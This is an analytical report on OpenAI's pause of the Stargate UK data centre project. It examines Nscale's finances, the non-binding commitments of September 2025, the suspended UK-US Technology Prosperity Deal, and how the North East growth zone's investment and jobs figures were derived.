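# OpenAI's pause of the Stargate UK data centre project

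## The companies involved and how an AI data centre deal works

Stargate UK is a plan by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, to run its artificial intelligence models on computers in Britain. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2025 with its partners Nvidia, which designs the chips, and Nscale, a young London company that develops data centres, the buildings that house, power and cool large numbers of computers. On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing regulation and the cost of energy. Those reasons are hard to assess without knowing who was going to build and pay for Stargate UK.

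### OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale

OpenAI earns its money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from developers who build its models into their own products. Britain is among its top five markets for both, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025). The company needs computing power for training and inference. Training builds a model from data and can occupy many chips for months. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at a site in Abilene, Texas, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody sends it a request. OpenAI mentioned only inference when it described Stargate UK.

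Both jobs run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed to draw images that do many simple calculations at once. Companies often measure the size of an AI data centre in GPUs. Nvidia is the leading supplier, and it also invests in companies that buy from it. In September 2025 it pledged to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cited a report that much of this money would probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Nvidia also holds shares in Nscale. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia committed $2 billion of the convertible financing (money that can later turn into shares) that Nscale agreed in September 2026. Nscale told investors that Nvidia does not have to give it priority for chips or a better price in return.

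Nscale, by far the smallest of the three companies, was to do the building work. It dates from 29 May 2024, less than sixteen months before the Stargate UK announcement. Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* traces it to Arkon Energy, a business with Australian roots that ran sites in Ohio and Norway for cryptocurrency mining, the energy-intensive computation that earns new bitcoins. Josh Payne, who co-founded Arkon, became Nscale's chief executive. At the end of 2023 Payne wrote that Arkon had begun that year with 30 megawatts in operation and now had a funded portfolio of 330. A megawatt (MW) is a unit of electrical power. A thousand of them make a gigawatt (GW), enough for roughly 750,000 American homes by the comparison in The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, so Arkon's 30 MW at the start of 2023 matched the demand of a small town.

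Moving from bitcoin to AI made sense for miners, who already had large electricity supplies and knew how to run rooms packed with hot chips, as The Next Web pointed out. AI had also become far more profitable per megawatt than mining.

Nscale had no record of building at the size it was now promising. In autumn 2025 most of its finished capacity was in Norway, with the flagship at Glomfjord. It had no data centre running in Britain, only a site at Loughton in Essex that it hoped to open in late 2026. British ministers had been praising the company since January 2025, when it was about eight months old and had yet to file accounts. A government press release that month listed it among "our leading home-grown success stories". Computer Weekly doubted that Nscale was "home-grown", since four of its seven directors lived in the United States and one in Australia.

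The accounts that Nscale later published, ahead of a planned listing on the New York Stock Exchange, show how small it was. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that revenue was $19.1 million in 2024 and $33.0 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose to $140.6 million and the net loss to $1.02 billion. By November 2026, Nscale had about $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts, but only $6.4 billion of that was active, according to Dina's figures.

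Nscale might still have been able to build Stargate UK. Microsoft and Anthropic, which could have chosen other suppliers, have signed very large contracts with it. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reported that investors valued it at $14.6 billion in March 2026, a month before the pause. But a company with $33 million of yearly revenue cannot pay for a large data centre from its own funds.

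### Stargate in the United States and OpenAI for Countries

The name Stargate comes from an American programme. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank had financial responsibility and OpenAI had operational responsibility, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). The software and cloud company Oracle and the investment firm MGX also put in equity. In September 2025 the partners added five sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years, according to SoftBank (2025).

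Planned capacity in projects of this kind far exceeds what has been built. The research group Epoch AI tracks the Stargate sites, partly by satellite. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), updated two weeks after the British pause, found work under way at seven American sites but only about 0.3 GW in operation, all of it at Abilene. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had already reached its American goal of 10 GW, years early. It must have been counting capacity under contract, most of which was not yet operating. Readers of any Stargate announcement, including the British one, need to check whether a figure refers to contracted or operating capacity.

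OpenAI has also changed how it pays for capacity. After the January 2025 launch, its staff toured the country looking for sites of 800 MW to 1.2 GW that OpenAI or a sister company might build on. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* reports that it could not raise the money and turned to renting. By spring 2026 OpenAI was calling Stargate an "umbrella" for its computing strategy, and the Financial Times reported that the joint venture was in practice dead, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first party Stargate data centers*. In a typical newer deal, from August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on an Ohio campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

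OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 to take the Stargate programme abroad, with a first goal of ten projects. It said many governments had asked for their own Stargates (OpenAI, 2025). Each partner country would get data centre capacity on its own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a fund for local start-ups. In return, it would invest in expanding the global Stargate project, which OpenAI described as a way to keep AI under American leadership. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first partnership, with the United Arab Emirates. Norway followed that summer and Britain that autumn.

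Much of the appeal to governments is sovereign compute, meaning computing capacity that a country can use under its own law and control. People disagree about how much control the term requires, and a data centre in England that runs an American company's models on American chips is a borderline case. The British government has promised to expand the country's sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030.

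### From a site to a running data centre

A developer such as Nscale first buys or leases a site at its own expense, or finds a partner that has one. For the Norwegian Stargate project, the industrial group Aker put $285 million in cash and land into Nscale and received 9.3% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

The developer then needs planning permission, normally from the local council. It pays for the application and bears the loss if the council refuses. British governments have wanted to shorten this step, and since 2024 ministers have stepped in to review refusals of data centres. They have also created AI growth zones, where developers of AI data centres get help with planning and power. Computer Weekly's *The UK government’s AI growth zones strategy* describes the ideal site as having access to at least 500 MW,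 preferably on old industrial land. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire. The second includes Cobalt Park near Newcastle, the only place OpenAI named for Stargate UK. Private companies still have to fund the data centres in these zones.

Besides permission to build, a data centre needs a grid connection, which is both the right to draw a stated amount of power from the network and the physical link that carries it. Getting one is mostly a matter of waiting. In Northern Virginia, the densest data centre region in the United States, the wait grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Some American developers build their own power stations instead of waiting. This is expensive (SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on the one in Ohio), and the power stations need permits too. At a Stargate campus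 in Shackelford County, Texas, the first permit for on-site gas engines covered less than half of what the campus needs, and the supplier obtained a larger one only in November 2026, when construction was well under way, as Michael Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter.

Spending up to this point is usually small compared with what follows. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one Stargate site in Texas at $32.5 billion for 857 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt, in *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026). At the same rate, a 50 MW data centre, the size of the first phase that Nscale planned in Essex, would cost about $1.9 billion, more than fifty times Nscale's 2025 revenue. British costs will differ, but not by enough for the developer to avoid borrowing.

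Lenders want to know where the repayments will come from, and an empty data centre earns nothing. Many developers offer the chips as security, but chips are poor security on their own because Nvidia keeps releasing better ones. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that the chips in a new data centre may already be a generation old on the day it opens, and that nobody agrees what older ones are worth. So lenders look for an offtake contract, in which a customer agrees to buy or rent capacity that someone else builds. If the customer is solvent and has promised to pay for several years, its payments can cover the interest and repay the loan. The customer whose contract makes the project possible to finance is called the anchor tenant. A developer may talk to banks earlier, but in practice the anchor tenant has to sign before the large loans arrive.

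Nscale's borrowing follows this order. In February 2026 it announced a $1.4 billion delayed draw loan, secured on GPUs, to buy the equipment for "multiple contracts" in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK (Nscale, 2026). With this type of loan, the lenders commit the full sum and the borrower takes it in stages. Nscale had apparently taken very little by the end of June, when its total debt was $137.4 million. On 31 August it closed about $3 billion of further secured loan commitments for GPUs, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. By the end of September its debt was $5.5 billion.

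A signed customer does not guarantee a loan. Nscale's agreements with Anthropic are worth up to $44.6 billion, but Nscale said in its September filing that nobody had yet committed the financing to build what they require. Without a signed customer, though, a developer has very little to show a bank, so it matters whether an announcement describes a binding contract. A memorandum of understanding, such as the one OpenAI signed with the British government in July 2025, states shared intentions in writing and normally creates no legal duty to build or spend. A letter of intent, such as the one under which Nscale may supply Microsoft with 1.35 GW in the United States, is usually not much firmer. For Stargate UK, OpenAI undertook to "explore offtake", which is weaker than an offtake contract and would not, on its own, support a loan.

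Once the finance is in place, a company buys the chips and takes on the risk that they lose value. The buyer may not be the company that uses the chips; at the Milam site in Texas, SoftBank owns them and OpenAI runs its models on them. In Nscale's deals, Nscale generally buys the chips with borrowed money. As a supplier, Nvidia takes the least risk at this step because it has sold its chips whether or not the tenant does well, though its shares in Nscale still expose it to the outcome.

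Once the data centre is running, the tenant pays for the capacity and the developer repays the lenders. GPUs draw power day and night, so electricity is a large part of the running cost. Depending on the contract, the operator either includes power in the price of the computing or passes the cost on directly, but a tenant comparing countries will face a high electricity price either way. Before signing, the tenant has spent almost nothing on the project and can easily withdraw. If it does, the developer may already have paid for the land, the planning application and a place in the grid queue, and must find another tenant or bear those costs itself.

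## The September 2025 announcement and what each party promised

OpenAI made its 2025 promises in two documents, a memorandum with the British government in July and an announcement with Nvidia and Nscale in September. Neither obliged it to rent any chips, which is largely why it could easily pause Stargate UK in 2026.

### From the action plan to the July memorandum

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, introduced the AI growth zones and the target of a twentyfold expansion in compute. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wanted to "mainline" AI into the veins of the nation and that his government relied largely on American investment to do it. The government therefore needed American companies that would build in Britain or rent what others built there.

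On 21 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum of understanding, which OpenAI (2025) presented as a way to help deliver the plan's goals. In the UK government's published text, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to look for uses of advanced models in government and business and to share technical information on risks. This sharing may mean more work between OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the capabilities and dangers of advanced models.

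In the memorandum's two bullet points on infrastructure, OpenAI "will work with DSIT", Kyle's department, "to identify potential routes" to the plan's infrastructure priorities. This "may include exploring" OpenAI's participation in AI growth zones, and the two sides "may also explore" building research facilities. The memorandum specifies no site, sum of money, number of chips or date. It is "voluntary, not legally binding", according to its closing paragraph. Even if it were binding, it would be hard to find anything in the infrastructure section that OpenAI could break.

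That paragraph also leaves the government free to buy from any supplier. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* pointed out that ministers could accept a deal on Anthropic's Claude models if the company offered one. This was a disadvantage for Stargate UK, because OpenAI would soon name public services as a main use for its British capacity, and the government had not committed to buying any.

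*Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, argues that politicians like memoranda because they can announce something important without the hard parts, procurement and delivery. Engadget suspected that OpenAI wanted officials to depend on its tools and then favour it in policy. Neither offers much evidence about motives, and a more innocent explanation is that a company and a ministry often want a statement of intent before they start detailed talks. The July memorandum did lead to more specific plans, and eight weeks later OpenAI had named two partners, a site and a number of GPUs.

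### What the four parties undertook

OpenAI, Nvidia, Nscale and the government published their statements on 16 September, the day Donald Trump landed at Stansted for his second state visit. The next day's programme was at Windsor Castle with King Charles, according to Reuters' *UK and US agree $42 billion tech pact to mark Trump's visit* (2025). *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments* (Nolan, 2025) reported that American technology executives accompanied the president. The parties probably chose the date more because of the state visit than because of progress on any contract.

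OpenAI wrote that it "will explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs in Q1 2026" and that the number could later grow to 31,000. It committed only to exploring, and "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so renting no GPUs would be consistent with the statement. OpenAI gave no date for reaching 31,000. "In Q1 2026" could refer to when the chips would start work or to when OpenAI would do its exploring. If it meant the exploring, OpenAI may have done exactly what it announced, because it paused the project nine days after the quarter ended on 31 March.

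OpenAI gave no figure for investment or for the rent it might pay. As a tenant, it would not normally pay for the building. Its only other commitment was to bring the OpenAI Academy, its AI training programme, to Britain to support the government's aim of training 7.5 million workers by 2030.

Nscale was to provide the capacity. Nscale (2025) described Stargate UK as "an overarching infrastructure platform" across several sites and repeated OpenAI's sentence about exploring offtake, but gave no power figure for the project and no delivery date of its own. The same press release is much more specific about Nscale's other British project, the Loughton data centre in Essex, where Nscale and Microsoft "have entered a commitment" for 50 MW and 23,040 GPUs, with delivery in the first quarter of 2027.

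Nscale advertised an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain, which included 23,040 for Microsoft, 4,600 for an Nvidia cloud service and the full 31,000 for OpenAI. More than half of the total was therefore chips that OpenAI had mentioned only as a possibility.

Nvidia promised to provide access to its most advanced GPUs, which in practice means selling them. Nvidia (2025) was the most definite of the four about timing. It expected Stargate UK's chips to be running in Nscale's British data centres "by 2026", with OpenAI using them to serve GPT-5, then its newest model. The announcement ends with the usual legal notice to investors in US-listed companies that such forward-looking statements are not guarantees.

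The government contributed a new AI growth zone in the North East. It expected Cobalt Park to host some of the first Stargate UK chips, according to its press release on the visit, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. The government offered no public money for the project and did not promise to become a customer. OpenAI had said the capacity was for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, finance and national security, but none of the four statements names a public body or a bank that had agreed to use it.

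Others soon repeated the plan without OpenAI's cautious wording. According to the summary in MLex's *OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale to launch AI compute project Stargate UK* (2025), the technology ministry said an initial 8,000 GPUs would come "early next year". The summary also reports £30 billion of private investment, promised or hoped for, in the new growth zone. Nolan wrote that the project "will start with 8,000 GPUs in 2026". Anyone who followed the news that week could reasonably have believed that OpenAI had ordered 8,000 chips.

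The early date was also hard to believe, because Nscale had no data centre running in Britain and the chips for Loughton, its most advanced British project, were not due until 2027. To have 8,000 GPUs working for OpenAI by the end of March 2026, Nscale would have had to install them within about six months, almost certainly in a building someone else already ran.

None of the partners gave the size of Stargate UK in megawatts or pounds, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Loughton's 50 MW for 23,040 GPUs comes to about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 8,000 GPUs of the first phase would need about 17 MW and the 31,000 of the full version about 67 MW, less than 1% of OpenAI's 10 GW goal in the United States. Nvidia expected that it and its partners would invest up to £11 billion in Britain for up to 120,000 GPUs, or about £92,000 per chip. At that price, the first phase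 would cost around £730 million and the full version £2.8 billion. The project was small for OpenAI, but even the first phase would have cost many times Nscale's yearly revenue.

### The £31 billion package

The government presented Stargate UK as part of a package in which American technology companies would invest more than £31 billion in British AI. The government listed each company's pledges separately.

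| Company | Amount in the government's list | What the company undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and running costs over four years, including the Loughton supercomputer |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years of spending, including a data centre at Waltham Cross and research at Google DeepMind |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data centre capacity and operations, partly in Scotland with the British firm DataVita |
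| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Extra spending on its British business through 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | A first investment in computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres, with over £100 million for an expansion west of London |
| Scale AI | £39 million | A larger European headquarters in London, over two years |
| Nvidia | None | Chips for its partners' data centres, and investment in start-ups |
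| Nscale | None | Up to 58,640 GPUs, including 31,000 for OpenAI |
| OpenAI | None | To explore offtake of up to 8,000 GPUs |

The listed amounts add up to about £31.4 billion, so they are very likely the whole package. The total includes nothing from OpenAI, so the company's pause in April 2026 did not reduce it. The total exceeds £31 billion only because it includes the amount from AI Pathfinder, a British company.

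Nvidia's £11 billion should not be added to the other companies' pledges, because much of it is probably already counted under Microsoft's and CoreWeave's names. Nolan reported it as a pledge by Nvidia, but Nvidia said that it and its partners, including Nscale and CoreWeave, would invest "up to" that amount. The GPUs it covers include those for Microsoft at Loughton. Other totals from the same week are broader. A figure of £150 billion, for example, includes companies such as Blackstone and Palantir.

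Some pledges were much firmer than others. Google's was probably the safest, because part of it, the Waltham Cross data centre, was opening that week. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would be "good for every cent" and had already contracted for or bought the electricity its new data centres would need. Microsoft also had a named site, a developer and a delivery date. But by Nolan's account, only $15.5 billion of its roughly $30 billion was capital investment. The other $15.1 billion was for maintaining and expanding its British operations, and Microsoft would presumably have spent some of that anyway. Microsoft also later left Loughton, which shows that a firm pledge did not guarantee the particular project behind it.

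CoreWeave, BlackRock and AI Pathfinder each committed a sum of money to a specific place or partner, though the government's list gives no completion dates for these commitments. Salesforce extended a five-year investment it had announced in 2023. Nvidia and Nscale set only maximums, and the amount they delivered would depend on customer orders. OpenAI's pledge was the weakest of the ten because it was the only one that promised just to consider doing something.

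The government wrote that the £31 billion had "been injected into the UK today", but the figure combined spending plans, some of which ran until 2030. Seven months later, *Britain's AI script is going off the rails* (2026), an opinion column in The National, called it "a mystery" where the £31 billion had got to. Part of the explanation is that much of the money was not yet due.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

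The company pledges accompanied an agreement between the UK and US governments, the Technology Prosperity Deal, and news reports often treated the two as one. The text of the deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, is dated 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. It covers AI, civil nuclear energy, quantum technology and a few smaller fields such as 6G. On AI, the governments "intend to collaborate closely in the build-out of powerful AI infrastructure" and to promote exports of chips, data centres and models. The text does not mention Stargate UK or any company.

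Like the July memorandum, the Tech Prosperity Deal creates no "legally binding obligations". It does not commit either government to spend money or, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) noted, to change its laws in specific ways. BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic trade association, welcomed the deal but complained that its 27 commitments had no clear timelines or measurable targets. In *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, the group's analysts Lentini and Adam (2025) also warned that Britain would need affordable energy for the deal to achieve its aims. They wrote this in November 2025, five months before OpenAI gave energy costs as a reason for its pause.

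Under a clause in Section III that turned out to matter more than the rest, the deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on an earlier trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. That agreement covered tariffs on cars, steel, beef and other goods. It too was non-binding, and many of its terms were unfinished. Tying the two deals together gave each government a reason to stop cooperating on AI over a trade dispute.

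The United States suspended the technology deal within three months, British officials confirmed in mid-December. Washington was unhappy with the British digital services tax, with the rules on online safety and with limits on food imports, according to a New York Times report summarised in ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*. The digital services tax, introduced in 2020, takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Most of the companies that complain about it are American. A few weeks before the suspension, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had kept the tax in her Budget, as City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* reported.

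The official American reason was narrower. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, cited Section III and said that work could resume once Britain had made "substantial progress in implementing its commitments" on trade. His statement, reported in News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal*, does not mention the digital tax or online safety. The British side told reporters that Washington wanted trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

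The trade record gives the British account some support. *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2026), a review of the agreement's first year, found that Britain had carried out its concessions on beef and ethanol by December. By then the United States had not opened its quota for British beef, for which it published the rule only on 31 December, or delivered the promised steel and aluminium quotas. Kratsios had some grounds for complaint, because there was little progress on product standards and other non-tariff barriers, but the United States was at least as far behind. It seems more likely that Washington was using the technology deal as leverage over the digital tax and the rules on food and online safety. These disputes were already open during the state visit, when an American technology trade group told the Financial Times that "vital work" remained on online safety,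 competition enforcement and the digital tax.

The deal's suspension can at most have lowered the political value of Stargate UK, which OpenAI had announced as part of a celebration of the two countries' technology partnership. The deal had not supplied the project with money, planning permission, electricity or chips, so its suspension removed none of them. The timing is consistent with the suspension having hurt the project, since it came just before the quarter in which OpenAI was to explore offtake, but OpenAI gave other reasons when it paused.

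### Where the deal stands

The two governments resumed a small part of the deal, its work on civil nuclear energy, in January 2026, but the rest was still on hold in May, according to a summary of parliamentary correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026). The deal provides for a working group of ministers to set priorities. Lentini and Adam had expected the group to meet by mid-March 2026, but Britain's position in May was that it would meet only when cooperation resumed in full.

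Members of Parliament who asked about the group got vague replies. In April, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan referred to discussions on "future governance and delivery timelines" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). In June, the department replied to a similar question that ministerial talks were continuing, but gave no date or membership for the group (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026).

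On the same day as the June answer, Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, told a conference in Brussels that the deal had led to £300 billion of commercial activity across the Atlantic. He proposed a similar deal with the European Union, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026). The £300 billion is almost ten times the September package. Most of the deal was not in operation when Kyle spoke, and it had never committed anyone to invest, so it is difficult to see how it could have caused that much activity.

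The dispute over the digital tax continued under Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026. In August, after the Trump administration had threatened a 100% tariff and insisted it was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). The government seems to want to replace the tax with an international one once that exists, rather than abolish it immediately. Civil society groups have urged Burnham not to trade it away. By late October, according to Kirkwood, the technology deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table", but talks on the tax and online safety were still stuck.

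On 20 November 2026, Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Such a tax would be close to the opposite of the deal he had signed at Chequers, under which the two governments would promote exports of data centres. He said he had not yet told his own officials and gave no details, so it is unclear whether the tax would affect a project like Stargate UK, where a British company would build the data centre and OpenAI would only rent the chips.

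## Cobalt Park and the £30 billion growth zone figure

The UK government announced an AI growth zone for the North East of England on the same day as Stargate UK and covered both in one press release, *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*. Ministers expected the zone to create more than 5,000 jobs and attract up to £30 billion of private investment. The only money with a named investor, £10 billion, was for a different data centre on a different site, and most of the jobs seem to come from a forecast by that data centre's operator. A quick reader could easily have credited OpenAI with a good part of the investment and jobs.

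### Which of the two sites was OpenAI's

The government invited bids for growth zones in February 2025 and received more than 200 expressions of interest, according to Computer Weekly's *Government confirms North East as location of second AI growth zone*. Winning areas get help with planning and power, including cheaper electricity in eligible places, but not much cash. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* puts the government's initial contribution at up to £5 million per zone, for things like start-up support and helping local firms adopt AI. English councils also keep the extra business rates (a tax on commercial property) from the zone for 25 years, so they gain most if the zone is built.

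The North East zone has two sites. One is Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, just outside Newcastle. The software company Sage has its headquarters there. Three data centres already operate on the park, with their own electricity supply from the National Grid. Customers rent space in them for their own machines, an arrangement called colocation.

The other site is further up the coast in Northumberland, on former Blyth Power Station land at Cambois. Officials call it either Blyth or Cambois. Renaissance Land, a developer owned by the American investment firm Blackstone, plans a six-million-square-foot data centre there, and its consultants applied for permission for the first phase in August 2025, according to Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East*. QTS, Blackstone's data centre company, will run it.

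Cobalt Park was the only site that OpenAI or the government named for Stargate UK. OpenAI wrote that it expected the project to use "a number of sites, including Cobalt Park". The government introduced Stargate UK with the words "Separate from the Blackstone investment". Some later news reports added Blyth, the zone's second site. The Independent's *OpenAI says energy costs and regulation hold back major UK investment* (2026), for example, listed "Cobalt Park near Newcastle and Blyth". Reporters probably knew the zone had two sites and assumed that OpenAI would use both.

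OpenAI's phrase "a number of sites" could include Blyth, but this is very unlikely because the partners wanted the first chips in early 2026 and QTS does not expect to open at Cambois until 2028.

### How £10 billion became £30 billion

Blackstone's £10 billion for Blyth makes up a third of the £30 billion figure. The government attributed the other £20 billion to "future partners" whom the new growth zone status might attract. It did not name any of them or say what they would build, and the press release contains no calculation. The only justification given is the growth zone status, which the government described as "providing the potential" for the extra money.

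The £30 billion figure may be a rough estimate of the cost of filling the zone with data centres, including their chips. The government expected the zone's electrical capacity to reach 1.1 GW within six years. Epoch AI put the cost of a Stargate site in Texas at about $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that rate, 1.1 GW of data centres would cost about $42 billion, or £31 billion at the exchange rate of the time. If so, Blackstone would pay for the buildings and power equipment, and the "future partners" would be the tenants who fill them with chips. No official has given this as the basis for the figure, and the match may be a coincidence. Even if £30 billion is a fair estimate of what a full zone would cost, it is not evidence that anyone has agreed to pay for one.

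Even the first £10 billion was less certain than the government suggested. The government wrote in a press release that Blackstone had "already committed" the money, but in the same release James Seppala, the chairman of Blackstone Europe, called it "£10 billion of projected investment by Blackstone funds". Seppala's wording is probably more accurate, because a firm that builds in phases can slow down or stop if tenants do not appear.

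Descriptions of the further £20 billion became more certain over time. The government began its press release with "up to £30 billion" but dropped the "up to" a few lines later. Computer Weekly reported that partners were now expected to put the further £20 billion into the Blyth development. In May 2026, a month after OpenAI's pause, the North East Combined Authority, the regional body led by the North East's mayor, published a draft plan for the zone. The *North East AI Growth Zone Prospectus* (2026) said that private partners "are planning to invest £30 billion" over the next decade, but the only investment it identified was still the £10 billion at Cambois.

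Ministers in London had meanwhile become more careful about investment figures. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament on 29 January 2026 gave expected private investment across all five growth zones as "at least £28 billion". That is less than the £30 billion given for the North East alone four months earlier, so the national total cannot have included all of the £20 billion, and quite possibly included none of it. After the second meeting of the North East zone's taskforce, in May, the UK government's *North East AI drive to boost local skills and business growth opportunities* mentioned only the £10 billion from Blackstone and QTS.

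The pause took very little away from the £30 billion. Even if Nscale and OpenAI are counted among the "future partners", the full version of Stargate UK, at roughly £2.8 billion, would have been less than a tenth of the total.

### Where the 5,000 jobs came from

The government claimed that the Cambois data centre would create 4,000 jobs. The best evidence on that figure comes from Foxglove, a campaign group that worked on the question with the Financial Times. When Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked for the source, the government cited Northumberland County Council. Foxglove then sent the council a freedom of information request, and the council replied that its source was QTS.

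So the figure came from the company that wanted to build, and the public heard it from ministers. Foxglove, an openly hostile critic, called this "laundering the sales pitch", but it also published the council's reply, so the figure can be traced without trusting the group. A company's forecast can be correct, but neither the council nor the government seems to have made its own estimate to check this one against.

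In the prospectus, the North East Combined Authority lists 4,300 jobs for QTS, of which 1,200 are in construction, 400 are operational and 2,700 are indirect. The construction jobs end when the building is finished, and the indirect jobs are mostly at suppliers, which could be anywhere. That leaves 400 permanent posts on the site, or one for every £25 million of investment. QTS has set a target of hiring half its workforce from within 25 miles.

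Dods Political Intelligence reports that the government was asked to divide the growth zones' projected jobs into construction, permanent and indirect. The government replied that it had made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs were or where they would be. It therefore had no basis for saying how many of these jobs would be near Blyth or Wallsend.

Nobody has published how the figure of 5,000 jobs for the whole North East zone was calculated. The combined authority's version of the September announcement, Serle's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* (2025), comes closest. After describing Blackstone's £10 billion and the potential £20 billion, Serle wrote that "such investment could create up to 5,000 jobs in the long term". The same article opens with "more than 5,000", so it is unclear whether the figure was rounded up or down.

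It seems likely that officials reached the 5,000 figure by starting from the QTS forecast for Cambois and adding a modest allowance for Cobalt Park and everything else. If the 5,000 jobs depended on all £30 billion, the first £10 billion would produce 4,300 jobs and the next £20 billion only 700, which would be odd.

The government used the same forecast for Wales. It promised 5,000 jobs from its South Wales growth zone, and when Foxglove asked for the source, officials said they had reached the figure by "conservatively scaling projected jobs" from Cambois. In the January statement, ministers expected up to 15,000 jobs from all five zones. If that total includes 5,000 each for the North East and South Wales, up to two-thirds of it is based on one company's forecast for one site.

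OpenAI and the government gave no jobs figure for Stargate UK. The first phase would have needed only about 17 MW, and data centres employ few people once they are running, so it would probably have added little to the total.

### What happened at Cobalt Park

On 24 September 2025, a week after the state visit, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the North East mayor, Kim McGuinness, launched a taskforce to get both sites running quickly. According to the UK government's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched to accelerate jobs*, the taskforce would work on planning problems, investment and access to energy, and the government expected construction to start "within weeks". Nscale was a member, but the government did not mention OpenAI as one.

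The promise about spades came true at Cambois, where QTS began enabling works, the preparation of a site before construction proper, in October. At Cobalt Park nobody had applied for planning permission for Stargate UK or started building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026), published on 4 July. (The scaffolding yard in the same article is at Loughton, the site of Nscale's separate project in Essex.)

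This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may appear. Nscale could have put the first 8,000 GPUs into existing data centres at Cobalt Park, possibly without a planning application or a new building. Guy Marsden, the park's director, advertised this option in September, saying that AI companies "can start here today". Nscale is doing something similar in its project with BT and Nvidia to place up to 14 MW of capacity in three existing BT sites. Renting existing space was also the only realistic way to have chips running by early 2026.

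Renting would have left other traces, such as a lease, an order for cooling equipment or an announcement from the data centres' owner. None of these appears in the official documents on the zone. The full 31,000 GPUs, at about 67 MW, would very probably have needed new buildings, and for those the missing planning application does matter. A developer serious about expanding in 2027 or 2028 would normally have started the paperwork by the summer of 2026. But OpenAI had already paused the project by then, and Nscale had no reason to pay for an application without a tenant.

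Cobalt Park's existing data centres have power, and Marsden spoke of "a clear pathway to expand power to around 500 MVA". A megavolt-ampere (MVA) is close to a megawatt for this purpose, so 500 MVA would be about seven times what the full Stargate UK needed. But Marsden was describing future capacity, not an existing grid connection, and he gave no date for the expansion. Neither he nor the government stated how much power the park could draw at the time or whether any of it was free for Nscale.

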